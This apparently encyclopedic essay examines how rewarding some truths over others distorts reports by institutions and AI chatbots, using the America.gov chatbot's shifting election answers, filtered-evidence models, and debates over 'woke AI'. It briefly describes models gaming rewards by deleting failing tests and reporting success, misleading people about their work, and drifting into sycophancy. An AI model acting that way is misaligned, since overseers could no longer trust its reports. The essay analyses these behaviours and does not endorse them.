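# Whether rewarding only some truths distorts what institutions and AI systems report

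## What it means to reward only some truths

Most institutions that report on the world are rewarded for their reports. Researchers get jobs by publishing articles, auditors earn fees for their opinions, and training scores some answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, higher than others. Such rewards can favour some true statements over others without favouring any false ones. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the resulting reports mislead people and whether they end up false.

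America.gov, a US government website built around a chatbot, is a recent case. The chatbot bases its answers on official government sources and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok as its language models. According to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, the National Design Studio, a federal design office, launched the site, and the General Services Administration hosts it. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in The Straits Times, describes how the chatbot answered on two consecutive days when asked whether there had been widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On launch day, 29 September 2026, it replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The next day it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." President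 Donald Trump, who lost that election to Joe Biden, maintains that he won it.

Other reporters saw a messier sequence. According to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, the refusals began on the first day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and included questions about his impeachments and felony convictions. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, got an answer about grocery prices that morning and a refusal in the afternoon, but by evening the chatbot was answering such questions again. The next morning, according to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, it refused questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and Barack Obama's birthplace, while a colleague in Arkansas who asked about the election was told that Biden won. By the time Lotz's article appeared that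 same day, the chatbot was giving its launch-day answers again.

Accounts of the chatbot's answers on inflation differ. AFP found that on 30 September it still contradicted Trump's claim that the country had its "worst inflation" ever under Biden. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* relays posts by CNN's Daniel Dale, who found that the chatbot refused to answer when he asked whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. Both accounts may be right, because the questions differed slightly and Lotz's colleagues got opposite replies to a single question within one morning.

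AFP also could not establish why the answers changed. The New Republic infers that someone at the General Services Administration altered the chatbot, but its evidence is the change itself. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. David Nesting, a former federal technology official whom Lotz consulted, lists innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the limit of what a model treats as too political that the reply varies by chance; Gemini and Grok may answer differently; and the site stores some replies for up to two hours and reuses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that chance could explain the change, but that the guardrails could also be steering replies towards what the president or his party wants.

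### Silence, paltering, fabrication and bullshit

The *source* is the person, institution or trained system that makes the reports, and the *audience* is the people who form beliefs from them. *Distortion* is a gap between what the audience comes to believe and what the source's full evidence supports. For example, an AI system's refusal to discuss the 2020 election causes distortion if a user concludes from it that the result is in doubt, but not if the user already knows the result.

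That refusal is open silence, because the user at least learns that the chatbot is withholding a reply. Paltering gives the audience less warning. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from both passively leaving things out and actively stating falsehoods. One launch-day reply that Weissert quotes would become paltering if it were shortened. It paired the statement that federal sources show no widespread fraud that changed the result with a second sentence, "Isolated election crimes did occur and have been prosecuted." On its own, the second sentence would still be true, but a reader who had asked about a stolen election would conclude that the claim had some merit. The Los Angeles Times (2016) describes an actual case, in which a true remark about Richard Nixon's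 tax returns made it seem that he had released them while running for re-election. He released them, under audit, a year after he had won.

A source fabricates when it states as fact something its evidence does not support. The chatbot would have fabricated if it had said that federal assessments found enough fraud to change the result, because the records it draws on support the opposite.

Bullshit, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in a 1986 essay, is harder to classify because it can be true. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, summarises his idea as indifference to the facts and quotes him as saying that the essence of bullshit is that it is phony. Suppose the chatbot told users who seemed to believe in a stolen election that fraud had decided it, and told everyone else that it had not. The second group would get a correct answer, but the facts would have played no part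 in producing it. One can apply the word to a machine, without assuming it has attitudes, by asking whether its output would have changed if the facts had been different. A liar's statements normally would have, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

### How a score turns into behaviour

The *optimisation target* is the measure by which a source is paid, promoted, selected or trained. In a language model, the link between this measure and the output is fairly mechanical. During reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a scorer scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly, so that answers that scored above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. This process repeats a great many times.

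In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then use it to score far more answers than any group of raters could read. Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller, and the model sometimes replies that it relieves pain in most people and sometimes that it often causes nausea, both of which are true. If raters tend to prefer the answer about pain relief, training makes that answer more frequent and the warning rarer, though nobody has instructed the model to hide the nausea. Training favors true answers only to the extent that the scorer recognizes and rewards their truth. Where raters reward agreement or comfort, the same procedure can produce sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. How sycophantic real models become has to be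 measured.

Pay and promotion affect people similarly, except that people can anticipate the reward. An auditor paid by the company under audit knows which opinion will keep the client, and a junior researcher soon learns which results journals accept. Survival can skew reports even when no one anticipates a reward. If newsletters that print gloomy but accurate forecasts lose their subscribers and close, the remaining newsletters will be mostly cheerful, even if no editor changed a word. RLHF is more like the newsletters than the auditor, because it can produce a lopsided pattern of reports that no one, including the model, planned.

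Outsiders cannot tell what America.gov is optimised for. Google and Musk's company trained the underlying models, each using its own scores, and the site's operators then added instructions that the public cannot see. When replies change within hours, the cause is more likely to be chance, stored answers or new instructions than new training, which takes longer. A reward could still have influenced the staff who write the instructions, since they answer to an administration that the launch-day replies embarrassed, but the published accounts do not show that it did.

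### Three heads out of ten

How much an audience should learn from a true statement depends on how the source came to make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrated this with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin is biased to land either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and the two biases are equally likely before any flip. Someone who never says anything false flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis (2019) calculates this probability for two ways of choosing.

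In one case, the reporter always mentions the 4th, 6th and 9th flips, whatever they show. The probability that all three are heads is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, if the coin favours heads, and 1/27 if it favours tails. Three reported heads therefore move the odds that the coin favours heads from even to 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

In the other, the reporter mentions every flip that came up heads and no others. The seven unmentioned flips must then have been tails. Each head doubles the odds in favour of a heads-biased coin and each tail halves them, so three heads and seven tails leave odds of 8:128, or 1:16. The probability that the coin is heads-biased is 1/17, about 0.06.

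Under other rules, the same true report that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads tells us very little about the coin. For example, the reporter might pick three heads at random from however many turned up and say nothing about the other flips. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a tails-biased one also does so 70% of the time. The report therefore raises the odds that the coin is heads-biased to only about 1.4:1, a probability of 0.59.

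Davis also points out that an audience that knows the reporter's rule can always correct for it, even when the rule is to mention only heads. The harm comes from being wrong about the rule. Someone who thinks the heads-only reporter is impartial will assign a probability of 0.89 when the ten flips support 0.06. With enough flips, a reporter can lead such an audience to almost any belief by choosing which flips to mention. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still give about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, which is enough for a trusted reporter to convince the audience that it favours tails.

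*Selection by question* is choosing what to report on without regard to the answer, as when the reporter settles on three flips beforehand. *Selection by answer* is reporting or withholding a finding because of its content. GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* calls much the same thing "filtered evidence", meaning evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Selection by question can still leave an audience with an inaccurate picture. If the seven flips that the impartial reporter left out were all tails, the audience's belief of 0.89 is far from what the full record supports. But the error is not biased in either direction. If we average what the full record would support over every possible result of those seven flips, weighting each result by its probability given the three heads, we get exactly 0.89. Selection by answer, when the audience does not know of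 it, always pushes belief in the same direction.

The chatbot's refusals look like selection by question, because their wording excludes political commentary without mentioning what the answer would be. Some launch-day refusals clearly were selection by question. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims*, which relays CNN's tests, reports that the chatbot declined certain questions because the answers needed information from outside the federal government. But Obama's birthplace is hardly commentary, and a certified election result is official information. The New Republic reports an odder case, in which the chatbot was asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other social services under Trump's budget law. It first gave the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that 10.4 million would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it responded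 to the same question by refusing to estimate how legislation changes benefits, even though the site is meant to help people with federal benefits.

A rule about which questions to answer can also be an indirect choice about which answers to give. If officials read the launch-day replies, disliked them and barred the whole topic, every later refusal would follow a rule that mentions only questions, but the officials would have made that rule because of the answers. The user loses the finding whether the rule is about questions or answers. Oddly, a user who knew of a policy to decline whenever the record contradicts the president would lose nothing, because they could infer the contradiction from the refusal.

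Paired questions would help to show whether a chatbot is refusing a topic or refusing particular answers. A chatbot that declines to name the winner of either the 2016 or the 2020 election may be following a rule about election results. If it reliably names Trump for 2016 but declines to answer for 2020, it is selecting by answer. The tester would have to repeat each question many times because the replies varied so much. The press reports are a poor substitute for this test. Reporters mostly asked about claims they expected the record to contradict, and on those questions a ban on politics and a ban on unwelcome answers produce the same refusals. AFP still got the inflation answer on 30 September, and the election answer returned later that day. This is some evidence against a thorough and lasting filter of either kind, but it does not rule out a crude or short-lived one.

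There are roughly three views about such cases. One is that truth must come first, because a source that lets another goal decide what it reports will sooner or later mislead. Davis offers an argument for this view by extending the coin example to a society split into hostile factions. Another is that selecting truths need not mislead, since every report leaves something out and an audience that knows how the truths were selected can allow for it. The third is that the effect depends on whether a source is rewarded for taking up certain questions or for reaching certain answers. People who hold these views disagree about whether audiences correct for what a source leaves out, and whether selection among truths turns into falsehood when the reward is strong enough. They also disagree about whether distortion on a rewarded subject spreads to other subjects or to what people inside an institution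 believe, and whether anyone can repair the damage while the other goals remain in place.

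## The view that truth must come first

People who hold this view think that nobody can rely on what a source reports once the source puts another goal above truth or level with it. They accept goals that rank below truth, so a university can also want its graduates to find work, and a chatbot can also be polite.

### One purpose for a university

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, applied the view to universities in a lecture at Duke University in September 2016. He summarised the lecture in *Why Universities Must Choose One Telos*, an essay for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinion in higher education. Telos is Greek for an end or purpose, and Haidt argues that a university's telos is truth, just as a physician's is healing. He saw leading American universities adopting social justice as a second and equal purpose. He objects that an institution "must have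 one and only one highest and inviolable good", and that a university that tries to honour two will fall into incoherence and internal conflict.

Haidt's reason comes from the psychology of motivated reasoning. People demand less evidence for claims they want to believe than for claims they don't. Scholars do the same, so those who set out to support a political agenda almost always find support for it and rarely notice their bias. Scholars with different motives normally limit the damage by trying to refute the result, a check that Haidt calls "institutionalized disconfirmation". He thinks this check has failed in the humanities and most social sciences because hardly any conservatives or libertarians remain there to carry it out. Where a cause has become sacred, colleagues punish unwelcome explanations that they would once have tried to refute. For example, he says that a university devoted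 to social justice teaches students to infer discrimination from a shortage of women in technical jobs, whereas one devoted to truth would treat the shortage as a reason to investigate whether discrimination was the cause.

This mechanism depends less on a university's official purpose than on who works there. If everyone in a department shares one political outlook, making truth the university's official purpose will not produce a colleague who wants to refute the department's favourite findings. A university with a religious or social mission could preserve the mechanism by hiring and protecting people who doubt the mission. Haidt accepts that individual students can pursue both truth and justice, which fits this reading because one person's motives do little harm when others have different ones.

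Critics have also asked why the purposes have to compete. In *truth, justice, and the purposes of a university*, Levine points out that Haidt separates two kinds of justice. Haidt says that ending unequal treatment never conflicts with truth, but that equalising outcomes regardless of their cause does. A university could then pursue equal treatment without compromising truth. Haidt's wording allows this, because a "highest" good implies lower ones, and he rules out only ranking two goods equally at the top.

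Different roles can also have different purposes. An admissions office can aim at fairness while a historian deciding what a document shows does not. Haidt accepts such a division between professions. He praises Amazon and Google as businesses that help him find truth as a scholar, but objects when doctors start to see patients as opportunities for profit. A similar division inside a university would be harder to maintain if, for example, the admissions office commissioned research on its own results.

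A writer for The New Atlantis objects that people who promote social justice in universities think their beliefs are true, so they would not agree that they rank anything above truth. The writer still thinks Haidt has a point, but says their fault is treating the most fundamental questions about justice as already answered.

### Why one falsehood needs others

Haidt relies on people to check each other, while Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) relies on the way facts are connected. Events leave traces, and a false statement about an event will conflict with some of them. Yudkowsky imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a certain Californian beach. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who does not know geology cannot guard against this. One lie can therefore require others. Someone explains an absence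 as a business trip, then has to claim that the negotiations were confidential, and then, when the listener offers to call the boss to say thank you, that the boss is out of the office.

Yudkowsky later extended the argument from facts to rules of reasoning. A creationist who denies that humans evolved would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain and much else, so the creationist finds it easier to misrepresent the theory of evolution. When scientists object, the creationist has to misrepresent the rules of science too, such as what it means to call something a theory. People can deceive themselves in the same way. Someone with no evidence for the dragon in their garage may tell a doubter that beliefs about dragons do not need evidence. Yudkowsky calls the stock of such excuses the Dark Side. They are the most damaging result of the process, because a bad rule adopted to protect one belief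 can protect any other.

This process happens only if somebody asks the next question and the source answers it. Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that most people never check, so even blatant lies succeed, and that a skilled liar alters only small details that are hard to verify. One asked how connected facts could help anyone catch an AI lying about its goals before it acted on them. When Yudkowsky reused his pebble example with a pebble from a driveway, a geologist told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so the lie would have gone undetected. He took this as more proof that laypeople do not know what experts know, but it also shows that a liar can escape detection by luck.

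Yudkowsky grants that not all lies spin out of control, and that silence carries less of this risk than lying. His argument therefore applies less well to a source rewarded for only some truths, which may never need to say anything false. A chatbot that declines to say who won the 2020 election has no false statement to protect. But it must also decline related questions, such as who took office in January 2021, or the first refusal achieves nothing. Silence can therefore spread too, depriving the audience of more information, but it does not require anyone to adopt bad rules of reasoning.

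*Why Truth First?* (2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, argues for a fixed policy of putting truth first. A sceptic describes a woman in the distant past whose belief in an afterlife makes her happier and affects nobody else. The preacher who speaks for truth concedes that she is better off believing it. But he says that real people live among ideas that compete to spread, and that arguing a belief is *good to hold* is an easy way to get a falsehood accepted, because such an argument conflicts with very little, while a false factual claim at least conflicts with other facts. He compares the policy of ignoring these arguments to the firewall on an insecure computer, which is worth keeping up even if some of what it blocks is harmless. One commenter doubted that this would protect ordinary people, because the factual claims that people fight over tend to be hard to verify.

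### Musk and HAL 9000

Elon Musk makes a similar argument about AI. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that making an AI "politically correct" means programming it to lie, by having it say things it does not believe or giving it incompatible axioms. He thinks this could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk tells the story, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith without letting them learn what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead.

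HAL is fictional, and even as an illustration it fits Haidt's argument better than Musk's. HAL's trouble comes from two absolute orders that conflict. A further order that the crew's lives outranked the secret would have saved the astronauts, but HAL would still have been deceiving them. Musk's conclusion also depends largely on his definition of political correctness. If it means saying what one does not believe, then training an AI to be politically correct is by definition training it to lie. Which developers' training fits that description remains an open question.

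Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so it seems possible to seek truth in only one field. Musk answered that their physics had to be truthful to work, and that people stuck in a system need not believe in it. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument that compulsory falsehoods spread, because it implies that a physicist can repeat the party line and still get the physics right.

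Patel also pointed out that politics takes up little of a model's training. Most of the computation goes into solving problems, where a model can earn its reward by deleting the test that its program fails and then reporting success. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that a model could still fool people about what it had done. A developer who removed every political instruction would still be training the model to satisfy a scorer that makes mistakes.

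The nearest real case to Musk's warning comes from Google. *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*, a Bloomberg column (Lee, 2025), reports that the company had adjusted its Gemini chatbot so that a request to draw a lawyer would not always produce a white man. In February 2024 Gemini began producing female popes and Black Nazis, and Google apologised. The goal of variety had overridden accuracy in requests that the company had not had in mind. But an unnamed lawyer has no real appearance to get wrong, so Google could have pursued variety in such pictures and put accuracy first in historical ones, which is the kind of ranking that Haidt's critics propose.

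### A society of Blues and Greens

The popes and the business trip are examples of falsehoods, but in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis considers what happens when people under social pressure report only truths. He imagines a society with two factions, the Blues and the Greens, where facts arrive at random. A third are easier to present as support for the Blues, a third as support for the Greens, and a third are gray, meaning that neither side can use them.

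In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones is suspected of being a secret Blue. The further their reports fall below that 3:1 ratio, the worse the online pile-ons, denied promotions and lost friendships they face as punishment. There is no official censor, and people who privately agree with the offender may join in to protect themselves. An honest reporter passes on facts of all three colours in equal numbers, and so looks like a Blue partisan.

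To estimate the harm, Davis supposes that nine facts bear on a public decision: three green, three gray and three blue. The quality of the decision is proportional to the entropy of the discussion, which measures how evenly people's attention is spread over the facts. If *p* is a fact's share of all mentions, the entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the facts. When the public hears all nine equally often, each has a share of 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17. Green partisans report the green and gray facts and block the blue ones, which leaves six equal shares and an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58.

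Truth-seekers who keep to the 3:1 norm do better than the partisans. Each of them can report only one blue fact, but different people choose different ones, so all three reach the public. If each green or gray fact gets three mentions and each blue fact gets one, there are 21 mentions. Six facts then have a share of 1/7 each and three have a share of 1/21 each, so the score is 6/7 × log₂ 7 + 1/7 × log₂ 21, or 3.03.

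On this measure the norm looks fairly mild, since the truth-seekers avoid about three quarters of the loss that the partisans cause. A commenter objected that hiding three rolls of one colour is not the same as having only six honest rolls. Six honest rolls would typically include two of each colour, while the partisans' six include no blue. Entropy does not depend on colour, so it is the same for both. A cruder measure, the share of blue among blue and green mentions, differs between them.

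| What the public hears | Entropy score | Blue share of blue and green mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All nine facts equally often | 3.17 | 50% |
| Six facts, two of each colour | 2.58 | 50% |
| Six facts, none of them blue (partisans) | 2.58 | 0% |
| All nine facts, blue ones a third as often (constrained truth-seekers) | 3.03 | 25% |

By this measure, the constrained truth-seekers avoid only half of the damage the partisans do. People who weigh a fact by how often they hear it would lean Green on a question where the evidence is even, while people who count each fact once would hear all nine facts and lose nothing. The harm depends heavily on how the audience treats repetition, which the model leaves out.

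Other comments differ on how much harm filtering does. One reader expected Green newspapers to print the weakest blue points, which would make the papers look fair while keeping the strong points from their readers. That would do more harm than the 3:1 ratio suggests. Another thought that real factions let some opposing claims through, because people repeat their opponents' claims to mock them. Davis asks readers to be sceptical of the assumptions, and admits that choosing them to make filtering look harmful would itself be filtering.

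Davis's argument depends less on the figures than on how the truth-seekers describe themselves. Their community claims to be fearlessly honest, but its savvier members report only what won't get them punished. Newcomers who believe this claim make the same mistake as someone who thinks the heads-only reporter is impartial.

### The shared argument

Haidt, Yudkowsky, Musk and Davis start from different cases, but one can assemble a common argument from them.

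1. A source that ranks another goal above truth will sometimes come across findings that threaten that goal.
2. When it does, it will withhold, soften or deny them.
3. Findings are connected, so protecting the goal from one finding means interfering with others, and eventually with the rules for judging evidence.
4. The audience cannot tell which reports the source has interfered with.
5. So the audience cannot rely on the source, even on subjects where the goal and the truth never conflicted.

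The second premise is nearly true by definition, since ranking a goal above truth mostly means acting against unwelcome findings. The first, third and fourth are empirical, and each can be false. A pharmacy chain may care more about profit than truth and still have no reason to misreport its opening hours. Experiments can test whether interference spreads, and Patel's physicists suggest that it need not. An audience can sometimes tell whose interests a speaker serves, as jurors can when they know that a defence lawyer speaks for the accused. Haidt and Davis could drop the claim that interference spreads and keep most of their case, but Yudkowsky and Musk could not.

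The conclusion is also too strong. An audience that cannot identify the affected reports should trust all of them somewhat less, depending on how common the affected ones are. If a source interferes with one report in a thousand, its audience can still rely on it for most purposes. In science, researchers can estimate the rate by counting the unwelcome findings that are never published.

### Who decides what is true

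Even if a developer accepts the argument for ranking truth first, somebody has to decide which answers are true before training can reward them. Bailey and Schneider (2023) raised this problem in *AI Shouldn’t Decide What’s True*, after Musk announced plans for "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". They argue that a belief is justified only if the process behind it is transparent, and that nobody can work out a chatbot's reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. They also warn that anyone with access to the model or its training data could bias it, and users would still see it as the voice of reason.

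Musk's company xAI later built Grok, and Lee describes two problems with its instructions in 2025. In February, they included an order to ignore any news source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee's unauthorised change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a topic Musk himself had raised, in answer to unrelated questions. The company blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot follows. That prompt instructed Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

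When a user asked how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust, Grok gave the figure of about six million but said it was sceptical of that figure "without primary evidence". xAI called the reply a programming error. Lee thinks Grok was following its prompt, although his only evidence is that the reply matches the prompt. If he is right, an instruction to seek truth made Grok less accurate, because whoever wrote the instruction took truth-seeking to mean distrusting sources that are correct.

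Lee has a similar problem. He writes that the truth itself has the "woke" bias that Musk complains of, and he lists as facts that the 2020 election was fair and that diversity programmes have measurable benefits for companies and societies. The evidence about the election is far more conclusive. A developer who trained a model on Lee's list would be treating the benefits of diversity programmes as settled when researchers still argue about them. The New Atlantis writer accuses universities of treating open questions the same way.

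The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

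Without naming Google, the order cites Gemini's pictures as an example of a model that put another goal ahead of accuracy. But DEI is the only ideology it names, and its definition of DEI includes using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as well as suppressing facts about race or sex. Whether unconscious bias affects behaviour is a research question, so a model that reported evidence that it does could satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still appear to breach the neutrality principle. Trump described the order's purpose in less neutral terms than those in the order, saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

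The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies should also identify which transparency terms a vendor must meet to be paid, and which would let the agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued guidance for its own contracts, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

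Under these terms, vendors are paid partly for truth-seeking, but the government, as the customer, judges whether they have delivered it. The official record of the 2020 election contradicts the president, who heads that government. A vendor whose model gives the documented answer follows the order's text but may still displease the people who enforce it. The two principles do not mention refusals, so a model that declines the question may be safer to sell.

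## The view that selecting truths need not mislead

People who hold this view argue that omission is not a fault in itself, because every report leaves something out. Philosophers have mostly defended selection as unavoidable, while economists have worked out when an audience can correct for it.

### Significant truths

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that moral and political judgments have a place in choosing research projects. Later in the book, he writes that science aims "not to discover any old truth but to discover significant truths". He compares scientists with mapmakers, according to the Carnegie Council's account of the book. A society's interests shape both what it puts on its maps and what its scientists study.

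In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor illustrates the reasoning with two doors. One hides the exact distance between two grains of sand, and the other hides the fact that stars form when clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse. Almost anyone would rather open the second door, and many philosophers conclude that inquirers want significance as well as truth. Treanor complains that they usually only sketch this argument. A sceptic could reply that someone who learns how stars form simply learns more truth, because the fact about stars covers billions of objects and the fact about sand covers two.

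*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) explains that we cannot rank inquiries by counting the truths they could turn up, because most could turn up infinitely many. Nor is a truth significant just because it leads to others, since some truths lead only to more trivia. Kitcher concludes that significance depends on what people care about, which includes satisfying their curiosity as well as meeting practical needs. Significance can also change. Researchers once studied how syphilis varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to its cause. They lost interest after the discovery of the bacillus, though the facts about climate were as true as before.

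This argument supports choosing which questions to study, but Kitcher does not extend it to choosing which answers to report. A chemist may study a molecule because an earlier generation wanted to protect workers from hazardous conditions, but Kitcher thinks it absurd to say that those values show up in the structure the chemist reports. The same distinction applies to maps. A walking map that leaves out bus routes misleads nobody, whereas if a resort's map of water tests showed only the beaches that passed, the whole coast would look clean.

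Kitcher's account could still allow results to be selected for the answers they give at one stage. He calls science "well-ordered" if it pursues the projects that citizens would choose after learning about each other's preferences and hearing from experts what research is possible. Magnus describes a further stage, in which citizens see the results and decide how to apply and disseminate them. They could then hold back results they dislike, so Kitcher's ideal would need an extra rule to prevent this.

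### Research that Kitcher would not start

Kitcher also argues that scientists should leave some questions alone. He imagines a society that once believed that members of a disadvantaged group were naturally unsuited to certain roles. People now reject the belief in public, but many still hold it in private. Some researchers propose to test it. Kitcher supposes that their evidence will probably be inconclusive, and that a biased public would treat the belief as nearly certain when a reliable assessment would give it a probability of about 0.5. Apparent support for the belief would lead the government to cut social programmes, while evidence against it would change few minds. The group can therefore expect only harm from the research.

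Kitcher suspects that some research on racial and sexual differences meets these conditions, though he admits that showing its social effects would take detailed sociological work. If he is right, an honest and complete report could leave the public further from the evidence than no report at all. This argument for selection is strong because it does not depend on valuing anything above accurate belief. The scientists would also be selecting by question, since they would decide before they had any results. But somebody has to predict that the evidence will be inconclusive and that the public will misread it, and Galileo's opponents might have made similar predictions. Kitcher answers that the public was biased against Galileo's conclusions, so the conditions did not hold.

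Kitcher mentions a more modest proposal from critics of the biologist E. O. Wilson in the 1970s, who wanted stricter standards of evidence for claims that would do great harm if wrong. This is closer to selecting findings by their answer than abandoning a subject is. A journal that followed the proposal would publish weak studies that found no difference between groups and reject equally weak ones that found a difference. Readers who did not know the policy would overestimate the evidence for equality.

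Kitcher thinks scientists should refrain from such research, but he opposes banning it because people would take a ban as a sign that officials were hiding "an uncomfortable truth". A child who asked why nobody studied the subject would hear that everyone knows what the research would show. The ban would then strengthen the belief it was supposed to weaken.

### Dangerous truths

Some truths can cause harm even when the audience understands them perfectly. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one example, but a general idea or a demonstration that something is possible can be enough for a skilled person to cause harm. Bostrom also lists kinds of ignorance that most people accept, such as keeping prejudicial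 information from jurors and not telling patients in a clinical trial whether they are taking a placebo. He does not estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information, so his paper does not settle when information should be withheld.

A laboratory that withholds a pathogen's sequence because of what the sequence contains is selecting by answer. This need not distort what the public believes, because the laboratory can still report that the pathogen is lethal and explain how it spreads. Selection can mislead when the dangerous detail is itself the finding. Suppose laboratories test twenty changes to a virus, find that four make it more contagious, and publish only the other sixteen results. Readers would conclude that such changes are harmless. The laboratories could correct this impression by announcing their policy, but readers who knew about all twenty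 tests could then work out that four changes made the virus more contagious, which is part of what the laboratories wanted to hide.

So danger can justify selection by answer, but only if the false impression does less harm than the truth would. Suppression can also backfire. Bostrom warns that an enemy who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull and which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

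### How silence gives a seller away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that when a salesman can withhold information about his product, buyers will assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis that year. Their result, which economists call unravelling, is the best support for the view that selection need not mislead, because in their models the audience learns the truth even from sources who care only about money.

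Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $9,000, with all values equally common. Each owner has an inspection report that proves what the car is worth. If no owner shows the report, buyers will pay the average value, $4,500. Anyone whose car is worth more than that gains by showing the report. The remaining cars are then worth $2,250 on average, so buyers will pay only that much for a car without a report. Owners of cars worth more than $2,250 then show their reports too, which lowers the average again. After ten rounds, buyers would pay less than $5 for a car without a report, and in the end only the owner of a worthless car has nothing to gain from showing the report.

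This works only if owners cannot forge a report and can show all of it at no cost. Buyers must also know that every owner has a report, notice when an owner does not show it, and realise that owners want a high price.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway when disclosure is costly. If showing the report costs an owner $500, unravelling stops at cars worth $1,000. Cars below that value are worth $500 on average, so buyers pay $500 for a car without a report. The owner of a $1,000 car gets $500 either way, while the owner of a $900 car would be left with only $400 after showing the report. In general, if the cost is *c*, the cutoff is the value *x* at which *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*, and doubling the cost doubles the range of values that owners conceal.

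In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when the audience is unsure whether the source has any evidence. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but that 100 of every 400 owners never had their cars inspected. Those cars are worth $4,500 on average. Of the other 300 owners, 100 have cars worth less than $3,000, averaging $1,500. If those 100 keep quiet, buyers see 200 cars without reports, worth $3,000 on average. Owners with reports on cars worth more than $3,000 will therefore show their reports, while those with reports on worse cars will pretend not to have one.

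In both cases, buyers pay the right price on average for silent owners' cars, although they do not know which of those cars are worse. When some owners have no report, they get $3,000 for cars worth $4,500 on average, and the owners who conceal their reports gain at their expense. Innocent silence also makes concealment harder to detect. If a chatbot often refuses questions for technical reasons, it is harder to infer anything from its refusal to say who won an election.

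### More evidence than the source can show

A source may also have room for only part of its evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, with examples that include a journalist choosing which stories to report about a political candidate. Suppose 60% of the true stories about a good candidate are favourable, compared with 40% of those about a bad one. If a newspaper has only one story and prints it, a favourable story moves the odds that the candidate is good from even to 3:2. If an editor who supports the candidate has ten stories and room for one, the chance that at least one is favourable is 99.99% for a good candidate and 99.4% for a bad one, so a favourable story in print gives readers almost no information about which kind of candidate it is.

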